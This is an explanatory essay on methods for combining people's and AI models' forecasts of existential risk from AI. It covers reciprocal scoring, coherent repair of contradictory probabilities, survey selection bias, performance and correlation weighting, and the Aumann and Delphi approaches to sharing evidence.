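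In a test of the method, 1,284 members of the public answered ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases several weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third through a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

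This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on short-term questions. But the matching group had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters who were competing for accuracy prizes. With p(doom), neither group would have an answer to be scored against.

Agreement between teams is weak evidence of accuracy. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in August 2020 how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and the total had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

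Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using evidence that only they have. Someone who finds an obscure report that raises their estimate may ignore it if they expect the other team to miss it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help when the evidence is an engineer's knowledge of unpublished experiments, which nobody on the other team could find.

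Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method because ordinary tournaments on existential risk give feedback too slowly. They argue that even modest gains in information, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, could save many lives. Their case rests on better incentives for forecasters, which would be useful under any pooling rule.

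Reciprocal scores can't settle which rule is best for p(doom), because the rule that scores best is the one that best predicts another group's median. That median depends on who is in the group. A superforecaster trying to match the tournament's AI experts on extinction should have answered 3%, and an AI expert trying to match the superforecasters should have answered 0.38%, regardless of what either believed.

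## How can contradictory answers be combined?

Most pooling theory assumes that each person's probabilities are coherent and that everybody answers the same questions. Real answers often break these assumptions. One person might give AI-caused extinction a probability of 12% and extinction from any cause 10%, although the second event includes the first. Two groups might receive different versions of a question and give answers that contradict each other. Sometimes every respondent is coherent and answers every question, but the summary of their answers is incoherent.

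### Medians that don't add up

The last problem is easy to produce with medians. Suppose three forecasters consider three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen:

| | Catastrophe | AI progress stalls | AI advances safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

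Medians can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and each of three people rules out a different one and gives the other two 50% each. The median for every outcome is then 50%, and the total is 150%. Probabilities calculated by averaging log odds separately for each outcome can also fail to total 100%.

Majority votes, which are medians if we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, have the same weakness. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online summary of a 2002 paper by Philip Pettit, explains that most members of a panel can accept each condition for a conclusion while most reject the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One panellist expects both, another only the first, and another only the second. Two of the three expect each step, but only one expects a catastrophe.

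Nobody's answers need correcting in these examples. An organiser who needs probabilities for the whole list can use the linear pool, or the logarithmic pool over all three outcomes. Both give each outcome in the table a probability of one third. Medians can still summarise the answers to each question, as long as readers don't treat them as one set of probabilities.

### Repairing one person's answers

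The respondent who said 12% and 10% did make a mistake. Coherentization replaces such answers with the nearest coherent ones.

The first step is to write down what coherence requires. If a is the probability of AI-caused extinction and e is the probability of extinction from any cause, a can't be higher than e. The next step is to choose a measure of distance. The usual choice is squared distance, which in percentage points is

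(a − 12)² + (e − 10)²

The last step is to find the coherent pair closest to the original answers. In that pair, e and a are equal, because raising e above a would only increase the distance. If both are x, the distance is (x − 12)² + (x − 10)², which is lowest at x = 11. Both answers therefore become 11%, at a distance of 2. Changing only one answer, to make both 10% or both 12%, would give a distance of 4.

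Other measures can give different results. If we add the distances without squaring them, every shared figure from 10% to 12% is equally good. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that depends on ratios, gives the geometric mean of 10.95% if we measure from the repaired answers to the originals. The choice of measure matters more for small probabilities. If someone said 1% for AI-caused extinction and 0.01% for extinction from any cause, squared distance would give 0.505% for both, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would give 0.1%.

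There is a good argument for repairing incoherent answers. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that, under any proper score, some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one whatever happens. The table adds up the Brier scores for the respondent's two answers (lower is better):

| | 12% and 10% | 11% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1.5844 | 1.5842 |
| Something else causes extinction | 0.8244 | 0.8042 |
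| No extinction | 0.0244 | 0.0242 |

The improvement is certain but tiny in two of the three cases. It also gives no reason to think the risk is near 11%.

Repairing contradictory answers can even hide what somebody meant. If the respondent read "any cause" as "any other cause", their answers were coherent and put the total risk of extinction at 22%, so changing the total to 11% halves their estimate. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, suggest that people who learn that their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent ones. That is reasonable for somebody who understood the questions, but an organiser should ask the respondent about the contradiction before correcting it.

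### Repairing before or after pooling

If several people give incoherent probabilities, an analyst can make each person's answers coherent and then pool them, or pool them first and make the result coherent. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) gives the example of two epidemiologists. Amira assigns 50% to a flu pandemic and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 20% and 60%.

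For a list of exclusive outcomes, squared distance adds the same amount to each probability. Amira's answers become 70% and 30%, and Benito's 30% and 70%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each person's probabilities by the same factor, which gives 83% and 17% for Amira, and 25% and 75% for Benito. With equal weights, the pooled probability of a pandemic is then:

| Pooling rule | Repair method | Repair, then pool | Pool, then repair |
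|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add the same amount | 50% | 50% |
| Linear | Multiply by the same factor | 54.2% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | Add the same amount | 50% | 56.4% |
| Logarithmic | Multiply by the same factor | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Repairing contradictory answers before pooling gives the same result as repairing them afterwards, provided the repair method suits the pooling rule. With the linear pool and repairs that minimize squared distance, averaging two people's repaired answers gives the same result as repairing their average. The order also makes no difference with the logarithmic pool if each person's two probabilities are repaired by multiplying both by the same factor, because this leaves their ratio unchanged and the pool depends only on the ratios.

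Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances corresponding to proper scores, only squared distance gives the same result whether answers are repaired before or after linear pooling. For logarithmic pooling, the only distance in that family that does so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the repaired answers. Pettigrew argues that an analyst should use one of these pairs, because otherwise the result depends on which step comes first, and nothing justifies either order.

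Logarithmic pooling and minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence can still give different results when people also answer questions about combinations of outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two coherent experts give a pandemic in 2019 probabilities of 20% and 60%, and both give 30% to one in 2020. Their probabilities for a pandemic in either year are therefore 50% and 90%. The linear pool of these is 70%. The logarithmic pool over the three exclusive outcomes (2019, 2020 or neither) gives 74.3%, but minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from all four answers gives 72.8%. Pettigrew counts this as a reason to prefer the linear pool and squared distance.

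A drawback of using squared distance is that it can reduce a small risk to zero. Suppose someone gives extinction 1% and each of two other outcomes 60%, for a total of 121%. The nearest coherent answers are 0%, 50% and 50%. Multiplying all three answers by the same factor would instead leave extinction at 0.8%.

### When people answer different questions

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 10% for a catastrophe caused by loss of control, but only 5% on the general question, which covered AI advances of every kind. These contradictory answers came from different respondents, because each respondent saw only one version of the question.

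Some of the gap may be due to chance. In the group with the general question, 53% answered below 10%. If just under half had done so, the median would have been about 10%. With 1,321 people in this group and about half as many in the other, a difference of three percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in five. But the medians Grace lists for the 2022 survey show the same pattern, so the wording probably matters too. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe a similar error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Naming a specific cause may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

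Grace concludes from the three versions that the median researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more, since a 5% risk within 100 years implies at least a 5% risk overall. The same reasoning supports a higher figure, because anyone who gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe from loss of control must, to be consistent, give at least 10% to one from AI advances of any kind. Changing both medians to 7.5% would remove the contradiction, but it would also hide the effect of wording. The organisers use several versions to detect that effect.

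Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a general method for such cases in 2006. Their coherent approximation principle looks for the coherent probabilities closest to everybody's answers taken together. With squared distance, it minimises

the sum of (group's probability − person's answer)² over every answer that anyone gave

Experts can choose which events to assess, because a skipped question adds nothing to the sum. In 2008 Predd and other colleagues extended the method to allow this in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. If every expert is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary mean.

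In an example from Predd and colleagues, three people each answer two of three questions:

| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | No answer |
| Bob | 60% | No answer | 40% |
| Chris | No answer | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of the answers given | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Coherent approximation | 67.5% | 15% | 15% |

Each of the three people gives coherent answers, but the mean probability that both events happen is higher than the mean probability of the second event alone. The coherent approximation replaces both means with their midpoint, because each is the mean of two answers. If more people had answered one of the questions, the result would be closer to that question's mean.

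Predd and colleagues tested a fast version of the method on five sets of forecasts about stocks, the economy, basketball and the Houston housing market. Each set came from 17 to 47 people, who each judged 34 simple and compound events. Averaged over the five sets, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.267 for the original answers, 0.232 after repairing each person's answers separately, 0.225 for plain averaging and 0.209 for the coherent approximation, which did best on every set. The coherent approximation beat separate repair on only one of the five sets when the measure was the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that didn't.

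### Do coherent people know more?

Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, proposed giving more weight to people whose answers need less repair. We can measure a person's incoherence as the distance from their answers to the nearest coherent ones, using the square root of the squared distance. One formula for the weight is then

weight = e^(−β × incoherence)

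where the analyst chooses β, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. With β = 10, a coherent person starts with a weight of 1, and the respondent who said 12% and 10% has a weight of 0.87. Someone who said 30% and 10% would have a weight of only 0.24.

In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues tested weights based on credibility, using nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. The weighted methods were significantly more accurate than the unweighted coherent approximation.

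In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues improved on a simple average by up to 30%. They did this by adjusting each person's answers to be consistent with one another and giving more weight to people whose original answers were more consistent. Their 58 students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one of the two. Related questions also help identify people who say 50% because they have no idea. Someone who gives 50% to Armstrong, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to "one of the two" is incoherent and gets less weight.

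But coherent answers can still be inaccurate. One person might give 0.1% both to AI-caused extinction and to extinction from any cause, and another might give 90% to both. Both sets of answers are coherent and get full weight, although the estimates differ by a factor of 900.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the students' answers together with a study of 2,858 people who solved statistical problems. Coherence weighting helped with both kinds of task. In the statistical problems, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so obeying them makes people more accurate. On factual questions, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the subject. Questions about AI catastrophe are more like the factual ones, and nobody can check whether the sign is reliable there. Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on one task was of limited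 use in predicting accuracy on another, and that the most extreme weights sometimes made the pooled answers worse. Weighting helped less when the format made it trivial to be coherent. If a survey shows related questions side by side, a respondent can get full weight just by checking the arithmetic.

### Filling in the missing answers

The coherent approximation principle can also give people less influence for skipping a question, even when their other answers already imply the missing one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, considers two people and three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. One person gives the outcomes 10%, 40% and 50%. The other gives the first two 20% and 60% and skips the third, which must then be 20% for their probabilities to be coherent. If we include this implied answer, the principle gives 15%, 50% and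 35%. If we leave it out, the result is 11.3%, 46.3% and 42.5%, which is closer to the first person's view.

Pettigrew argues that writing down an answer someone is already committed to should make no difference. One objection is that considering another outcome might have changed the person's other answers. Pettigrew replies that the requirement concerns what their actual opinions imply, whatever they would have thought in other circumstances.

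When someone's answers don't determine the missing probabilities, Pettigrew proposes filling the gaps with the least opinionated probabilities that fit their answers and evidence. These have the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur. One person gives the first outcome 80% and says nothing about the others, and another does the same for the second outcome. With no other evidence, the method fills in 80%, 10% and 10% for the first person, and 10%, 80% and 10% for the second. Their linear pool is 45%, 45% and 10%. The coherent approximation principle would give 50%, 50% and 0%, ruling out an outcome that neither person had ruled out.

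Pettigrew designed the method for groups that speak jointly, such as scientists writing a paper together. The lead author shouldn't attribute strong opinions to colleagues who never expressed them.

However, applying Pettigrew's method to the AI Impacts survey could attribute very strong opinions to people. A respondent might give 10% to a catastrophe from loss of control and never see the general question. The remaining 90% covers two possibilities, an AI catastrophe of another kind and no AI catastrophe. Without further evidence, the least opinionated answer is 45% for each, which puts the total risk from AI at 55%. Pooling that figure with another respondent's 5% answer to the general question, with equal weights, would give 30%. The method would allow for evidence that makes other kinds of AI catastrophe less likely, but the organisers don't know what evidence each respondent has. They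 could learn more by asking some respondents both questions, which would also show whether the same people give contradictory answers.

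## Whose probabilities should count, and how much?

An organiser has to choose whom to ask before choosing how to average, and the choice of people can matter more. Suppose an organiser recruits ten people from the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and each gives their group's figure of 20% or 0.12%:

| Panel | Mean | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
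| 8 concerned, 2 sceptical | 16.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
| 2 concerned, 8 sceptical | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.12% |

On the mostly concerned panel, the mean, the logarithmic pool and the median differ by at most a factor of 2.5. Replacing six of the panel's concerned members with sceptics divides the mean by four, the logarithmic pool by more than 20 and the median by more than 160. The choice of formula matters more on the sceptical panel, where the mean is 34 times the median.

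### How people end up on a panel

People often join AI safety because they are worried about AI, so the field's average risk estimate would be high even if its members had no special knowledge. Suppose 80% of AI researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 20% put it at 30%, for a mean of 7.6%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second move into safety work, the mean among safety researchers is about 25%. A survey of people who build AI isn't neutral either, because someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may decide not to build it, which lowers the average.

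Organisers introduce further selection when they choose whom to invite. The organisers of the 2026 Summit survey, whose median estimate was 25%, warned that the respondents were a self-selected group working on existential risk. A critic argued in the comments that the Summit had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by that cluster's leading figures and then polled them. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

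One of the organisers accepted that the event leaned towards that cluster but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. That part of the dispute was mostly about the survey's questions on funding priorities, but the guest list affects the risk estimates whatever people read beforehand. Another commenter named five schools of thought that should have been represented, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and an attendee thought that two or three of them were decently represented. A third commenter pointed out that people who study the present-day harms of AI were unlikely to come to a summit on existential security.

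AI Impacts avoided hand-picking experts by writing to everyone it could reach who had published at six AI venues, about 20,000 people, but only 15% took part. Of the respondents asked how likely extinction or disempowerment was at any time, 47% said at least 10%. Among everyone contacted, that share would be 7% if all the non-respondents would have answered below 10%, and 92% if they all would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey's size doesn't rule out either. If people at 10% or above were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be 31%.

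Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong worries about AI can't be responsible for that figure.

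This evidence is weaker against the opposite worry, that sceptics ignored the survey. A researcher who considers the subject silly may also have thought about it very little. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could be 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. Counting 10% of non-respondents as answering zero, and assuming the rest resemble the respondents, lowers the share of answers at 10% or above from 47% to 43% and the mean from 16.2% to 14.8%. The median stays at 5%.

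Some known biases work in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who responded gave higher estimates of risk. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

### Researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, and an organiser can identify them without judging their opinions. Grace argues that even if their answers are poor forecasts, they are informative because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. But building AI systems is a different skill from predicting their effects on society. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

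AI safety specialists have spent the most time on this question and already know the arguments that other people would have to learn before answering it. Their weakness is the selection described above. Superforecasters have proven records and no professional stake in the answer, but those records cover short time horizons, as *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes.

The XPT allows a limited comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

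| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but still did badly. Across all 38 questions with known answers, however, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

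The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect fast technological progress. On green technology, where progress was slow, the climate experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon captured from the air, the experts' median was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so the pattern is only suggestive.

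Knowledge of AI can't explain much of the AI experts' greater pessimism about extinction. The tournament's nuclear and biological specialists gave a median of 2%, much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Either studying any catastrophe teaches people something that superforecasters miss, or such work attracts people who already expect catastrophes. Researchers would need to survey people before they choose their careers and again afterwards to tell these explanations apart.

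### Giving more weight to those who saw it coming

In the model of one reliable expert, new evidence shifts a linear pool's weights towards whoever had thought that evidence more likely. In 1968 Howard Raiffa worked out exactly how far they must shift for the order of pooling and updating not to matter:

new weight = old weight × (member's probability for the evidence) / (pooled probability for the evidence)

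Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the idea with Daniel and Fang, who know equally much about horse racing but disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. Suppose Daniel gives a probability of 80% that she won and Fang gives 20%, and they then learn that she won. Daniel's weight rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 80%. If Daniel gives Sugar a 60% chance of winning today and Fang gives her 30%, the pool is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. With equal weights it would be 45%.

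We can try this on the XPT, treating the experts and the superforecasters as two members with equal starting weights. If the four AI results count as independent evidence, we multiply each group's four probabilities, and the experts' weight rises to 98%. If all four reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, each group's average is a better guide, and the experts' weight rises only to 72%. The median probability of AI-caused extinction was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Combining these medians gives 3.0% with the first set of weights and 2.3% with the second, compared with 1.7% with equal weights.

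This exercise is rough because it uses each group's answers from 2022, while Raiffa's rule applies to what the group would say about extinction after learning the results. The exercise also assumes that a group that is right about benchmarks is right about danger. But even giving the experts all the weight can't raise the pooled estimate above their own 3%, whereas an organiser who had invited different experts might have started from a much higher figure.

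### Different weights for different topics

A linear pool's probabilities may not add up to 100% if it gives each expert more weight on their own subject. In the earlier example, the AI researcher gave 10% to an AI catastrophe, 1% to one from an engineered virus and 89% to neither, while the virologist gave 2%, 5% and 93%. If each gets full weight on their own subject and they share the weight equally on "neither", the pooled probabilities are 10%, 5% and 91%. These add up to 106% because the experts' weights change from one outcome to the next.

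An organiser can still use specialists by arranging the questions in sequence and pooling conditional probabilities. The AI researcher supplies the chance of an AI catastrophe, 10%. The virologist supplies the chance of a viral catastrophe if there is no AI catastrophe, which is 5/98, or 5.1%. The group's figures are then 10% for AI, 4.6% for a virus and 85.4% for neither, which add up to 100%. Starting with the virus would give 9.6% for AI, so the order has a small effect here. In a multi-step argument about AI risk, the organiser could similarly give engineers more weight on whether a system is feasible, and economists more weight on whether companies would deploy it.

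### Weights from track records

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* describes a man who planned to ignore any professor who thought Nixon might be an extraterrestrial. He was using a crude calibration question. Roger Cooke's "classical model", published in 1991, uses calibration questions systematically. Experts estimate a set of quantities whose true values only the analyst knows, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each. On 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges.

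Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. The score is about 0.6 if four true values fall outside the expert's ranges, evenly split above and below, and about 0.0001 if ten do. The expert's weight in a linear pool is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

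No list of p(doom) answers supplies these data, but a survey could collect them by adding questions about AI that will soon have answers. Whether they would help is less clear. For any set of weights,

weighted mean = plain mean + (covariance of weights and answers) / (average weight)

Because short-term accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to estimates of existential risk, weighting people by accuracy would barely have changed the mean. The direction of any change could also depend on the test questions, since questions about AI benchmarks would favour the experts and questions about hydrogen prices would favour the superforecasters.

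Weights can also come from a long series of past forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe a way to learn weights for the logarithmic pool from one question to the next. The learned pool's total log score falls behind that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of the number of questions, so the average shortfall per question shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires roughly calibrated experts. Otherwise, one expert with half the weight could give the true outcome almost no probability and cause a loss that the pool never makes up. For existential catastrophe, there is no series of questions to learn from and no way to check whether somebody's 10% is calibrated.

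Even with plenty of data, using only the top forecasters can make a pooled estimate worse. On Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters, the pooled forecast of the five with the best reputations was less accurate than that of everyone else. Top groups of 20 or more did better than the rest, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Metaculus's performance-weighted algorithm, which includes every forecaster, mostly did better than both the top groups and the rest.

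In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed contribution weights, which depend on how much each person improves the crowd's forecasts rather than on individual accuracy. The analyst scores the crowd's past forecasts with and without each member and drops anyone who made them worse. Aitchison and colleagues used a similar test on AI forecasters. They tried all 101 allowed ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions, and then measured how far the best score fell when they excluded a given model. Excluding Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

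Those two models score low because each can replace the other, so their low scores don't show that the team could drop both. Calculating contribution weights also requires the crowd's scores on many resolved questions, which aren't available for p(doom).

The "surprisingly popular" method needs no resolved questions. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy introduced it in 2017 for cases where most people are wrong. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more common than they predicted. Suppose 60% of a group say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group expects 75% to say so. The method picks "no", because 40% gave that answer and only 25% were expected to. "No" is correct, and it beats its prediction because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it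 wrong.

A p(doom) survey could easily add the second question. If researchers expected only 30% of their colleagues to give at least 10%, the actual share of 47% would make that answer surprisingly popular. But nobody knows the risk of catastrophe the way some people know a state capital. The gap might exist only because worried researchers keep quiet at work and so underestimate how many others are worried.

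### Several votes from one source

Performance weights judge people one at a time, but a panel's value also depends on how much its members' errors overlap. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is just 0.1, the 1,321 people who answered one of AI Impacts' extinction questions count as about ten, and no number of extra respondents could raise that above ten.

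A community that shares its sources should therefore count as fewer people than it has members. Suppose 20 people who read the same essays and talk to each other all say 30%, while five unconnected people say 5%. The unweighted mean is 25%. If the 20 people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.9 independent people, and the weighted mean is 11.9%. If they all repeat one person's view, they count as one person, and the weighted mean is 9.2%. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* derives the best weights for a more general case, in which members share a prior and have overlapping data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also recommends much smaller weights for logarithmic pools than independent evidence would justify.

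Nobody has measured the correlations among experts' p(doom) estimates, so an analyst would have to guess them, and could easily do so in a partisan way. Safety researchers share memos and conferences, but machine-learning academics share teachers and journals, and superforecasters share methods. Giving less weight to overlapping estimates only among safety researchers, the more worried group, would lower the average for no good reason.

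### AI systems on the panel

AI forecasters now have records comparable to those of the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, down from 20 points a year earlier. The gap was far too small to be statistically significant, though professionals still took the top four individual places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, although it had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024.

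If superforecasters belong on the panel because of their scores, so do these systems. Both sets of scores are limited in the same way, because they come from questions settled within months rather than decades.

Duplication is a bigger problem with AI. An organiser can run one model a thousand times, so counting each answer as a vote would make the result arbitrary. Different models also tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula above, three such models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters.

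That comparison probably exaggerates the overlap. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters whose answers varied independently by about ten percentage points around 50% would have errors with a correlation of 0.96. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because models can be wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) still found that two models often agreed when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Including every bot hurt performance, as it did in Metaculus's spring tournament. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

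AI systems learn from text that includes people's published p(doom) estimates, so their answers may also partly repeat opinions that the survey has already counted. Chatbots can in turn influence respondents who consult them. Spiro found no clear sign of this on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer about AI risk, and has a commercial interest in what that answer is.

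For these reasons, an AI system's p(doom) is more useful reported alongside the human estimates than averaged with them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for other questions, listing three AI systems' forecasts and reasoning separately from the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community.

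## Should forecasters share their evidence before anyone averages?

Two people each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Each says there is a 50% chance that the coins differ, whichever side they saw. Neither learns anything from hearing the other's answer, because it would have been 50% either way. However many times they exchange probabilities, both stay at 50%, and so does any average of their answers. If they instead tell each other whether they saw heads or tails, both know whether the coins differ.

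The problem disappears if the second coin is slightly bent and lands heads 51% of the time. The person with the first coin then says 49% after seeing heads and 51% after seeing tails, so the other can work out which it was. But this works only if the first person gives an exact probability. If they round both figures to 50%, as many survey respondents would, the other person can't tell how the coin landed.

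### When announcing probabilities is enough

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let F be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, and suppose F includes that Alice's probability for the event is q and Bob's is r. Then Alice's probability is q for every observation she could have made that is consistent with F. Her probability given F is an average over those observations, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given F is r. Since Alice and Bob share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given F, so q = r.

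John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can get to that point. If each person could have made only a finite number of different observations, and they take turns announcing their current probabilities, they will agree after a finite number of announcements. Suppose nine scenarios are equally likely, and AI causes a catastrophe in scenarios 3 and 4. An engineer can tell whether the true scenario is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. An economist can tell whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is scenario 9. Each knows what the other can tell apart. The true scenario is number 1:

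| Speaker | Probability of catastrophe | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1/3 | Scenarios 7, 8 and 9 |
| Economist | 1/2 | Scenarios 5 and 6 |
| Engineer | 1/3 | Scenario 4 |
| Economist | 1/3 | Nothing new |

The engineer gives the same answer twice, but the second answer changes the economist's estimate because it rules out scenario 4. If the engineer had narrowed the possibilities down to that scenario, the second answer would have been 100%. The average of their first answers is 42%, but their combined evidence supports 33%.

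The coin example also fits the theorem, since both people say 50% from the start. People can therefore agree without having combined what they know.

These assumptions are hard to meet in practice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups whose members can each act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for everyone's honest probabilities to become common knowledge. If forecasters have heard each other out and still disagree, at least one of the assumptions must be false for them.

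### Experiments on discussion

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND so that experts could revise their answers after seeing each other's, without meeting. Between rounds, the experts receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons. The anonymity should stop senior or talkative members from dominating. In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

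Delphi has a good record on questions whose answers can be checked. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments found that Delphi panels beat the average of independent answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. The panels beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who saw only numbers, but the changes they made tended to be improvements.

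Sharing estimates without the reasons behind them can do little to improve a group's accuracy. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and some saw nothing. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of opinion and made people more confident, but did not make the group more accurate. For example, if two people at 10% and 50% both move to 30%, they now agree, but their mean is still 30%.

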